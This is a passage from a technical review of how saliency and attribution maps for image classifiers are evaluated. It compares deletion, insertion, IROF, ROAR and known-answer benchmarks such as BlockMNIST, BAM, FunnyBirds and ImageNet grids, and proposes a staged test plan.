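| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each part** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

A viewer of the heatmap can't tell whether covering the head would leave the answer unchanged or destroy it.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for such cases in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into a 7×7 grid and searched for small sets of patches that alone gave the VGG network at least 90% of its original confidence. A set counted only if no smaller part of it reached that level. Trying every combination would take too many runs, so they started with promising patches from a heatmap, added one patch at a time and kept the best 3 or 15 candidates at each step.

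For 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer (about a fifth of the area) were enough. When patches were chosen by their Grad-CAM scores, this was true for only about 50%. The result also depends on the baseline value, since small sets explained more images when the hidden patches were filled with a blurred copy instead of black.

It is less clear how many images have several such sets. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two sets per image if the sets share no patches, and about five if they can share one. But their breakdown lists just one set for 79% of images and two to five for 18% under the stricter rule, and just one for 59% and two to five for 31% under the looser rule. These figures are hard to reconcile with the averages. The search can miss sets, so the true share of images with several may be higher.

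Shitole and colleagues display the alternatives in a Structured Attention Graph. The top level shows up to three sets of patches, each enough for a confident prediction. Each step down removes one patch and shows the new confidence, so a large drop identifies a patch that mattered in that combination. For a goldfinch, the graph can show that different parts of the picture are each enough. People took longer to read these graphs than heatmaps, but they were better at predicting which of two partly covered images would score higher.

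### Region size and computation

Important combinations of regions are harder to find when the regions are smaller. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each ImageNet photograph into 64 superpixels. On some photographs, this splits the evidence into pieces that have little effect individually, so a search that adds one region at a time can start badly. One of their methods therefore starts with clusters of superpixels and switches to individual superpixels later. They note that the clusters are unsuitable as final explanations because they can mix parts of the object with background.

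For very large images, region size determines whether an explanation is feasible. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) explains a classifier that looks for tumours in microscope slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. The largest slide holds about 110,000 patches of 224×224 pixels, each the size of an ImageNet input. Larger regions reduce the number of classifier runs but can hide a small tumour. On a slide 100,000 pixels wide, one cell of a 7×7 grid would be more than 14,000 pixels across.

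Their method, WaFR, starts with a 4×4 grid and replaces one square at a time with a coarse version of itself. If this lowers the tumour score by more than a quarter of the largest drop at that level, WaFR divides the square into four and tests each part. With at most $k$ squares to divide per level and $\ell$ levels, the search takes no more than

$$17 + 4k\ell$$

runs. For an image 8,192 pixels wide and a smallest square of 8 pixels, there are eight levels. If only one square per level needs dividing, the search takes 49 runs, while covering every 8×8 square separately would take over a million. WaFR uses another 127 runs to rank the areas it did not examine closely.

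On the slides, WaFR took a median of 176 runs. Danese and colleagues measured how well its scores separated tumour patches from nearby tissue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WaFR reached 0.949, compared with 0.625 for occlusion with large squares. ShapBPT, which starts with single pixels, would have needed an estimated 1.8 terabytes of memory. Grad-CAM located tumours better than WaFR, but it requires access to the network's internals.

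WaFR saves computation by ignoring squares that seem unimportant on their own, so it can miss evidence that occurs more than once, such as two tumours that are each enough for the classification.

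## Do automatic scores obtained on MNIST predict scores on ImageNet?

Automatic scores on MNIST predict scores on ImageNet poorly. These scores measure an explanation's faithfulness by altering the image and recording the classifier's output, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the explanation helps people. In the most direct comparison, most methods did well on MNIST whichever score the researchers used, but the best method on ImageNet depended on the score. Two closely related methods ranked in opposite order on the two datasets. Some scores also become less reliable as images get larger.

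### How the scores work

The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-scored, and averages the classifier's output along the way. If $x_{-k}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scored pixels, then

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_{-k})$$

A good map makes the output fall quickly, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first. With $x_{+k}$ for the blank image plus $k$ pixels,

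$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_{+k})$$

and higher is better. Researchers also run both tests starting with the lowest-scored pixels. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels in the deletion test, because the images look less and less like the training data as more pixels disappear.

Both tests are still standard on ImageNet. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses them to compare methods, and adds other scores to check that its own method doesn't lead merely because of what it was trained to optimise.

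Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, adapted the deletion test to regions. IROF stands for iterative removal of features. It divides the photograph into segments, ranks them by the average absolute score of their pixels and replaces them one by one with the dataset's mean colour. With $x_{-l}$ for the image without its $l$ top segments, the score is the area above the resulting curve:

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{f(x_{-l})}{f(x)}\right)$$

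A higher IROF score is better. Dividing by the network's original output makes scores comparable across photographs and networks. A method that finds a few pixels whose removal disrupts the network's output can do well on deletion and badly on IROF, while one that finds the right region can do well on IROF and badly on deletion.

Deletion, insertion and IROF depend mostly on the top of the ranking. Sensitivity-n tests the whole map by removing random sets $S$ of $n$ pixels and checking whether the pixel scores predict the drop in output:

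$$\text{Sens}_n = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x \text{ without } S)\Big), \qquad |S|=n$$

Gevaert and colleagues calculate the correlation from 100 random sets. They also introduced a version that removes random sets of segments.

### Why 100 random sets are too few for a photograph

A photograph has 50,176 pixel scores, but 100 sets produce only 100 sums of those scores, so a map can change in at least 50,076 independent ways without altering any sum. If the photograph is divided into about 100 segments, there are roughly as many sums as unknown scores.

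Random sets of pixels are also too similar to one another. Suppose an object covers a quarter of the image and each set removes a tenth of the pixels or segments:

| What is removed | Number in the image | Average number removed from the object | Typical variation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a photograph | 50,176 | 1,254 | 29 (2%) |
| Pixels of an MNIST digit | 784 | 20 | 4 (19%) |
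| Segments | 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 (52%) |

On the photograph, each set of pixels covers nearly the same share of the object, so the output drops by nearly the same amount whichever set is removed, and the correlation depends on small fluctuations. When the sets are made of segments instead, some miss the object entirely and others cover a fifth of it.

Gevaert and colleagues repeated each calculation 100 times on the same 256 images and found that the advantage of segments was much larger for large images than for small ones. A low Sensitivity-n score on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to poor sampling as to a poor explanation.

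### Fourteen methods on eight datasets

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 explanation methods on three groups of datasets:

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | two convolutional layers and a small hidden layer |
| 32×32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | ResNet20 |
| 224×224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet18 |

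The test used 256 correctly classified images from each dataset and compared each method with a control heatmap that gave every pixel a random score. A method counted as better than the control only if its advantage was statistically significant ($p < 0.01$).

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most methods beat the random map on nearly all the scores. On the large-image datasets, the coarse methods (Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP) did well on different scores from the fine ones (DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines taken from the training images). Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the difference in coarseness may explain this split. Someone who tested only on MNIST would conclude that nearly every method worked, and would not learn that on larger images the choice of score affects which methods do well.

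A developer who chose between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP using MNIST scores would have picked DeepLIFT, which usually scored worse than DeepSHAP on ImageNet. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference image, and passes the differences back to the pixels. DeepSHAP averages this over several reference images to approximate Shapley values, which takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on roughly 60% to 80% of the images for most scores. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images for almost all the scores.

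Most scores also ranked the methods more consistently from one image to the next on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on the other datasets. But consistency did not clearly differ between medium and large images, so it did not fall steadily with image size.

Deletion and IROF also agreed more on small images. With about 100 segments per image, a segment of an MNIST image holds only about 8 pixels, so agreement on MNIST doesn't show that pixel and region tests will agree on ImageNet.

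Gevaert and colleagues could not use one score, Impact Coverage, on the small images. It measures how well an explanation's highest-scored pixels cover a patch added to fool the classifier, and they could generate such patches only for the three large-image datasets. On those datasets, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did significantly better than the other methods.

In a closer comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the selected scores. DeepSHAP did clearly better on IROF and on the number of pixels that had to be removed before the predicted class changed. The IROF result is unexpected because Grad-CAM scores regions and IROF removes them. It shows that a region-based test doesn't always favour a region-level method.

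### Is it the dataset or the network?

The network changed along with the dataset, so the reversal between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP could come from the images, the architecture or both. Researchers could separate these effects by training the same architecture on photographs and on digits enlarged to 224×224 pixels.

The medium-sized datasets provide some evidence that the content of the images can affect the results. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same image size, number of classes and network architecture. But on SVHN, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients all beat the random map on every score, while on CIFAR-10, coarse and fine methods already did well on different scores.

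Architecture also affects the rankings. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset, using six architectures and four datasets of large images (ImageNet, food, scenes and aerial photographs). They removed either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels first. The rankings of the methods differed widely between architectures, datasets and removal orders, but were very similar for copies of a network saved at different stages of the same training run. A ranking seems to depend on the network and data, so one obtained on ImageNet may not apply even to another set of photographs.

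Rieger and Hansen got more stable results with IROF. On 100 ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients and plain gradients across five networks, and the order was the same for a network that classifies skin diseases. On ImageNet, every method except LIME also beat their control heatmap, an edge detector. But on the skin images, the edge detector scored 30.3, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 29.2 and plain gradients at 25.7.

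### The baseline value can decide the winner

Deletion and insertion tests need a baseline value for the missing pixels, and no value is obviously right for photographs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can determine which explanation method scores best, even for a linear model.

Take $f(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$ and an image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, so the output is 1.5. Gradient × input gives the pixels 1 and 0.5 and removes $x_1$ first. The plain gradient gives them 1 and 5 and removes $x_2$ first. The table shows the output after each step of the deletion test:

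| How a pixel is "removed" | Gradient × input | Plain gradient | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to black (0) | 0.5, then 0 | 1.0, then 0 | Gradient × input |
| Darkened by 0.1 | 1.4, then 0.9 | 1.0, then 0.9 | Plain gradient |

Setting a pixel to black removes its whole contribution, $w_i x_i$. Darkening a pixel by a fixed amount, the same for every pixel, changes the output in proportion to its slope, $w_i$. Each method is best at predicting one of these changes, so the method that matches the chosen form of removal scores best on the test.

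The same problem occurs with real classifiers. Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 explanation methods to a ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried different baseline values, including constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and local averages, and the deletion ranking changed considerably. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network treated as very unlike its training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. Insertion starts from an entirely blank image, so it may mostly reward methods that quickly make the image look familiar to the network again.

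None of the existing baseline values tested removed information well while keeping the image similar to the network's training data. The network confidently assigned a class to most of the supposedly blank images. Filling the removed region with a realistic background doesn't solve the problem either. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator may replace the removed snow with more snow, leaving the evidence in place.

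Picard et al. instead generated an image for each network that produces zero activity just before the final layer. This gave a better compromise, but the image that represents missing information then differs between networks. They also tested the insertion score minus the deletion score, which other researchers had proposed as a more stable measure, but the ranking still changed with the baseline value. Both Muzellec et al. and Pihlgren and Främling relied on similar differences, so their ImageNet results may depend partly on how they removed pixels.

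Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found similar problems on much smaller images. They tested four explanation methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When they removed the highest-scored pixels first, gradient × input did best if they replaced the pixels with the dataset mean, and DeepSHAP did best if they used random colours. Removing the lowest-scored pixels first reversed the order, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best.

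Part of the reversal occurs because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas first removes little that the classifier needs. Tomsett and colleagues also found that the best method varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking of methods for every image and 0 means chance agreement, the most consistent test reached 0.48, well below the usual threshold of 0.65. They used one network and one dataset, and present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

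Gevaert and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about baseline values. They considered versions of the same test with different baseline values largely redundant, because the versions had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. But they calculated these correlations across images, separately for each explanation method, and then averaged them. Two versions can therefore rank images similarly for each method and still rank a different method best.

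The baseline value can also affect whether a test detects a difference. Rieger and Hansen compared plain gradients with random removal on 40 ImageNet photographs. With IROF, the p-value was 0.0000036 when they replaced segments with the mean colour, but 0.12, which is not significant, when they replaced them with black. Their text nevertheless describes all the p-values as below 0.05.

### Retraining the network after removal

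Remove and Retrain (ROAR) is designed to avoid testing a network on images unlike its training data. It computes a heatmap for every training image, replaces the highest-scored pixels with the mean colour and trains a new network on the altered images. It then measures the new network's accuracy on test images altered in the same way. If the heatmaps marked the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

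Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. The new network can learn from evidence that the original ignored and from the shape of the removed area. On MNIST, for example, if a map marks exactly the pen strokes and ROAR paints them dark grey, the digit remains visible as a grey figure on black. A map that found every relevant pixel could then get a poor score.

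The computation ROAR needs also grows quickly with image and network size. Retraining a small digit classifier is easy, but Rieger and Hansen report that ROAR's recommended procedure trains a ResNet50 25 times for each explanation method. They estimate that testing all their methods on ImageNet would take 241 days on eight graphics cards. Tomsett and colleagues add that ROAR only scores a method as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

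ROAD, a later alternative, skips the retraining and fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings. Its developers reported more consistent rankings, but Duan and colleagues found it no better than simple replacements when they tested a wider range of networks and datasets.

### Comparing fine and coarse maps

Deletion tests need to treat pixel-level and region-level maps differently, because removing the same number of pixels can remove very different amounts of information. The top 1% of a photograph's pixels is about 500. With Grad-CAM, these tend to form a solid patch about half the size of a cell in a 7×7 grid. With a plain gradient map, they may be specks scattered over the photograph, so the surrounding pixels still show most of what was there.

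*NObSP* (2026) therefore removes whole regions when testing Grad-CAM-style maps, and warns that no single score is neutral between kinds of explanation. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, who compare 13 methods on models that read documents, convert all maps to the same units before testing them. For images, these units are patches. They add up the scores in each group of features $G_k$ and correct for its size:

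$$a_k = \frac{\min_j |G_j|}{|G_k|}\sum_{i \in G_k} a_i$$

This formula halves the total of a group twice as large as the smallest one, so large groups don't rank higher merely because they contain more features. The result also depends on whether the conversion keeps the signs of the pixel scores. If half the pixels in a region score +1 and half score −1, this formula gives the region zero. IROF averages absolute values and gives it 1, the same as a region where every pixel supports the class.

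Even removing one pixel at a time is a different test on small images than on large ones. Tomsett and colleagues compare removing a single CIFAR-10 pixel to removing a 9×9 block from a 224×224 photograph.

### Tests that become too slow on large images

Some tests are practical on MNIST but not on full-sized images. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied Hsieh and colleagues' measure, which finds the smallest change to the marked pixels that alters the predicted class, to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They could not use it on chest X-rays of 224×224 pixels. Greedy-AS, the explanation method built on this measure, ran for hours without finishing, even on the smaller images, until they reduced its number of samples. Hsieh and colleagues had produced ImageNet examples, so the method can run on photographs, but testing many large images this way takes a lot of computation.

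Kiourti and colleagues also used a version of Sensitivity-n with a fixed set size. For MNIST they removed 392 pixels at a time, half the image. For the X-rays they removed at most 1,500 features, no more than 3% of the image, so that the calculation would finish in a reasonable time. Although the metric has the same name and formula in both cases, it measures the effect of removing half the image on MNIST and the effect of small, scattered changes on the X-rays.

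Their own new measure does work on the X-rays. It tests whether a heatmap stays similar when the input changes slightly and the class score stays close to the original. For each image, they train a small generator to produce such inputs. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for an X-ray, so 1,000 X-rays would take about 50 hours. A stable heatmap also isn't necessarily faithful. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their tests but had the lowest faithfulness score.

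Researchers still test new ways to evaluate explanations on MNIST first. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) proposes a framework for judging explanations of a model's uncertainty and demonstrates it on a table of wine measurements and on MNIST, so its only image results are for handwritten digits.

### Near-chance results on small images

Explanations can also fail on small images. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions could show if brightening a single pixel would raise or lower the model's output, and if the output responds strongly to that pixel. They found the true answers by changing the pixel by up to 10% of its range and running the network again.

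They trained ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and checked ten random pixels in each of 20 test images. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all came close to random guessing on both questions. On five tabular datasets, such as wine measurements, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method whose attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline and which treats each feature separately when the model does. Suppose a user must decide, from the attribution alone, which of two descriptions fits a flexible model's behavior near an image. In the worst case, the share of correct answers when the first description is true and the share when the second is true add up to no more than 1, which a coin flip also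 achieves.

A one-pixel example shows why. Let the pixel be 0.5 and the baseline 0, and take two models, $f(t) = t$ and $g(t) = \min(3t,\, 1-t)$. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the image, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the pixel 0.5 for both models. But brightening the pixel raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The attribution correctly describes the change in output from black to the present value, but not the effect of brightening the pixel further. The plain gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it distinguishes them, though only for small enough changes.

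These results are consistent with Gevaert and colleagues' finding that most methods beat a random map on MNIST. Deletion and similar tests replace pixels completely, usually many at once, while Bilodeau and colleagues changed one pixel slightly. Most random pixels in a digit image are also black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't indicate the direction of their effect. Single random pixels are a hard test for any heatmap, and few people would use a heatmap to study their effect. Still, a method can pass a deletion test on MNIST and not help predict how the same classifier responds to a small edit.

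For questions this specific, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of cases where a model is sensitive to small changes in ten chosen pixels, such as those of a watermark. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

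## Can test images with a known answer show whether a method works beyond digits?

Known-answer tests can show that a method's heatmaps are unfaithful on images more complex than digits. The experimenter builds images in which the classifier has to rely on a particular part, then checks whether the heatmap marks that part. In a deletion test, the experimenter has to infer which pixels matter from how the classifier responds to altered images. Passing a known-answer test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test images differ from ordinary photographs. The test also can't show whether people can understand the heatmap, because the scoring doesn't involve viewers.

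### Digits with an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST by stacking two 28×28 blocks in each image. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, regardless of class. Either block can be on top. A correct map has its high scores in the digit's block.

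A ResNet18 and a simple fully connected network both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the square's block to zero almost never changed their predictions. Yet plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted both blocks, and some of the ResNet's LRP maps highlighted only the square. An ordinary MNIST image can't reveal this error because it contains only the digit.

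When the digit was always on top, the gradient maps marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues therefore attribute the error to "feature leakage", in which a map marks places where evidence appears in other images. Suppose evidence can appear at pixel 1 or pixel 2 of a four-pixel image, and the network computes $f = x_1 + x_2$. For the image $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The gradient at pixel 1 is correct, since evidence there would raise the score, but pixel 1 contributed nothing to this image's score. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix this example, but it can't remove the square from a BlockMNIST map, because the square has bright pixels.

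Shah and colleagues also tested for the problem on ImageNet-10, which has 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes. They ranked each photograph's pixels by gradient and trained new networks on either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, the networks trained on the lowest-ranked ones were more accurate. This agrees with the BlockMNIST result but is weaker evidence, because the test, like ROAR, evaluates new networks rather than the one being explained.

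### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten objects with ten scenes. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each relied on:

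| Test images | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The object is far more important to the first network than to the second, but nobody knows exactly how high its score should be in either. Yang and Kim therefore measured how much a method's average score for the object differed between the two networks. Grad-CAM had the largest difference among the heatmap methods, while guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks.

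They also varied how informative a pasted dog was. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs during training, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene contained dogs, removing it cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this change closely, while the other heatmap methods' scores changed much less.

Another BAM test used a dog-like patch adjusted to leave the class scores almost unchanged. In over 80% of the images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the patch much higher attribution scores than the pixels it replaced. Plain gradients rarely overrated the patch but distinguished poorly between the object and scene classifiers, so a single BAM score can miss one of these results.

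A network trained on BAM may behave differently from one trained on photographs. Pasted objects have hard outlines and mismatched lighting, which the network can use to find them. Every object also appears in every scene, so the background doesn't help the network identify the object, whereas an ImageNet network may use the grass around an animal. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails this simpler test will probably fail harder ones too, but they don't claim that passing it guarantees correct maps of real photographs.

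### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids pasting by rendering 50 species of artificial bird. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the scenes vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. Researchers can remove a part and render the bird again, which leaves no hole to fill with a baseline value. Half the training images are missing randomly chosen parts, so incomplete birds are familiar to the network.

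Each part's importance is measured by how far the class score falls when that part is removed. A correct map ranks the five parts by the size of this drop. The table shows the average rank correlation between the map's order and the measured order for some of the 24 combinations of network and method. The values are converted from the paper's 0-to-1 scale. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the results.

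| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In the cases that Hesse and colleagues checked, retraining the network changed these correlations by no more than about 0.06. The correlations differ much more between architectures, so a method tested on one may do far worse on another. The methods were generally better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

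Hesse and colleagues also tested whether maps depend on the class being explained. They chose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checked whether the map for each species gave more weight to the parts it shared. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Integrated Gradients was right in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the network. Grad-CAM was right in 93% on VGG-16 but only 48% on the vision transformer.

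When the researchers tried real background images and textured parts in FunnyBirds, the results hardly changed. But FunnyBirds species differ in separate, nameable parts, so the dataset can't show how a method handles species that differ in plumage texture. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tests a new explanation method on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies a similar removal test to natural photographs, using a network trained partly on images with missing patches. These images are realistic, but the patches can cut across objects, unlike the bird parts in FunnyBirds.

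### Grids of ImageNet photographs

The grid pointing game uses real photographs and needs no special training. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) introduced it on small images, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, applied it to ImageNet. They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A correct map for one class puts all its positive scores in the cell that holds that class. With $a_p^+$ for the positive score of pixel $p$, cell $i$ gets

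$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} a_p^+}{\sum_{p} a_p^+}.$$

If the four cells have positive totals of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first cell scores 0.6. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. An edge detector loses the advantage it has on a single digit, because it produces the same map for all four classes. Its four shares add up to 1, so its average score over the classes is also exactly 0.25.

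On VGG11 and ResNet18, the pixel maps from gradient methods had almost as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it, while Grad-CAM did well. But Grad-CAM explains only the last stage of the network. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them at that stage. Blurring the pixel map from Integrated Gradients with a very wide filter also worked, and on VGG11 it did better than Grad-CAM. The pixel scores therefore contained information about the right location, but noise hid it until averaging removed the noise. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same trends in deeper networks such as VGG19 and ResNet152.

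Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *How to Probe* (2025) uses 3×3 grids, where chance is 0.11, while *DAVE* (2026) uses 2×2 grids, where chance is 0.25. A score of 0.3 is therefore nearly three times chance on the first but only slightly above chance on the second. *DAVE* also drops maps with no positive scores. Choosing confidently classified photographs leaves out the ambiguous ones, for which people may most need an explanation.

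The ordinary pointing game, a related test, can favor maps with large units because it counts a hit if any of the highest-scored pixels lies on the object. In a superpixel map, hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest score. *Playing the network backward* found that picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and Kernel SHAP.

### Is the known answer really known?

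A network may solve the task in a way the experimenter didn't intend. In one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two cells held different breeds of dog, and features of the second dog raised the score for the first dog's breed. A map that marked both dogs was faithful to the network but lost points for marking the second.

Rao and colleagues fixed this with a version called DiFull, which processes each photograph separately and gives each its own classification output. The other cells then can't affect the score, so any attribution there is wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so it marked both, although only one could affect the output. Gradient maps were almost perfect, but only because the gradient in a disconnected cell is always zero. DiFull can't show whether a map marks the right pixels within the correct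 cell.

The answer is less certain for BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues checked that removing the square did not change the predicted class, but it could still have changed the class score. Occlusion measures changes in that score, so when it highlights the square, covering parts of the square must have changed the score. The network might, for instance, use the square to locate the block that holds the digit.

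A network may not need all five parts to identify a FunnyBirds species, since the 50 species use only a few of the 2,592 possible combinations. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, both may score as unimportant in the removal test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats the parts as if they acted separately. For another score, they accept any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

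*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general objection to fixed answers. If the "correct" region is the same for every model, a map scores well for marking it even when the model used something else. This is a strong objection to using object outlines as the answer for ordinary photographs. It is weaker when the experimenter has confirmed what the particular network uses, as Yang and Kim did, or has prevented the network from using anything else, as in DiFull.

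### A test plan for a method shown only on MNIST

The following plan changes one thing at a time. It uses the same architecture throughout, such as a ResNet18 with 224×224 inputs, and enlarges the digits to fit, because architecture can determine the result. *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations* found this with very large synthetic images. An attention-based network's maps located the important objects in all seven scenarios, while a standard convolutional network's maps failed in six.

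The experimenter chooses the method's settings, including its baseline value, on the digits and then keeps them fixed. At each step, the experimenter compares the method's maps with random maps and an edge detector's output on the same images. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* uses random maps in a similar way, as a minimum that any real method should beat. Averaging all maps over the same small cells before the comparison makes it fair to both coarse and fine methods.

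| Step | Images | Result that counts against the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digits | a digit and an uninformative block in random positions | it scores no better than the edge detector |
| 2. Simple birds | a rendered bird and an uninformative object on a plain background; species differ in every part | it fails to favour the bird, so success on digits did not extend to another kind of object |
| 3. More complex images | the birds from step 2 on cluttered backgrounds | its lead over the controls disappears |
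| 4. More similar classes | the plain background from step 2, but two species that differ only in the beak | it marks shared parts as strongly as the beak |
| 5. Both changes | the similar species on cluttered backgrounds | it fails here after passing steps 3 and 4, so it can't handle the combination |
| 6. Photographs | 2×2 ImageNet grids, first of unrelated classes and then of dog breeds | it does no better than 0.25, or marks cells that can't affect the score |

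The uninformative object in step 2 is essential because an edge detector would put nearly all its score on a bird alone on a plain background, and so look excellent. In step 3, every species needs the same mix of backgrounds, or the network could learn to identify species by background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) follows this rule by placing geometric shapes on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. In steps 4 and 5, the map should explain the difference between the two species' scores, because identical wings may raise both.

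Before scoring any map in steps 1 to 5, the experimenter alters everything outside the supposedly important region and checks that the class score, or the difference between scores, barely changes. If it changes more than that, the network is using something outside the region, and the step isn't evidence for or against the method.

The important region changes size between steps, so raw shares are misleading. If $S$ is the method's share of positive attribution in the region and $C$ is the share of the better control, then

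$$\text{lead} = \frac{S - C}{1 - C}$$

is 0 for a method that only matches the control and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the method puts 0.90 of its attribution on the bird in step 2, where the edge detector manages 0.50. Its lead is 0.80. On cluttered backgrounds it gets 0.20 against 0.15, a lead of 0.06. In step 4 it puts 0.50 on the beak against 0.03, a lead of 0.48. The method would then have more trouble with complex images than with similar classes, and a developer could try averaging its scores over regions before giving it up.

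Step 6 should use both versions of the grid. Ordinary grids suit unrelated classes, but for dog breeds the experimenter should use DiFull, because in an ordinary grid one dog can affect another's score. Leaving DiFull's disconnected cells blank is not evidence in favor of a gradient method, because it would do so even if its map of the correct cell were noise. Gradient methods should therefore be judged on the ordinary grid, where a score near 0.25 would be evidence against the method unless covering the other cells shows that the network used them.

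## Do heatmaps help people understand ImageNet classifiers?

Heatmaps can help people understand a classifier of natural images, but the evidence that they help on ImageNet is weak. In one large experiment, people who studied heatmaps became no better than others at predicting when a network would confuse two species of fox. In another, Grad-CAM maps barely changed how well people judged whether a network's label was right. But heatmaps did help with two other sets of natural images, so the problem may be that the classes look alike, rather than that the images are photographs.

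### Learning to predict a classifier

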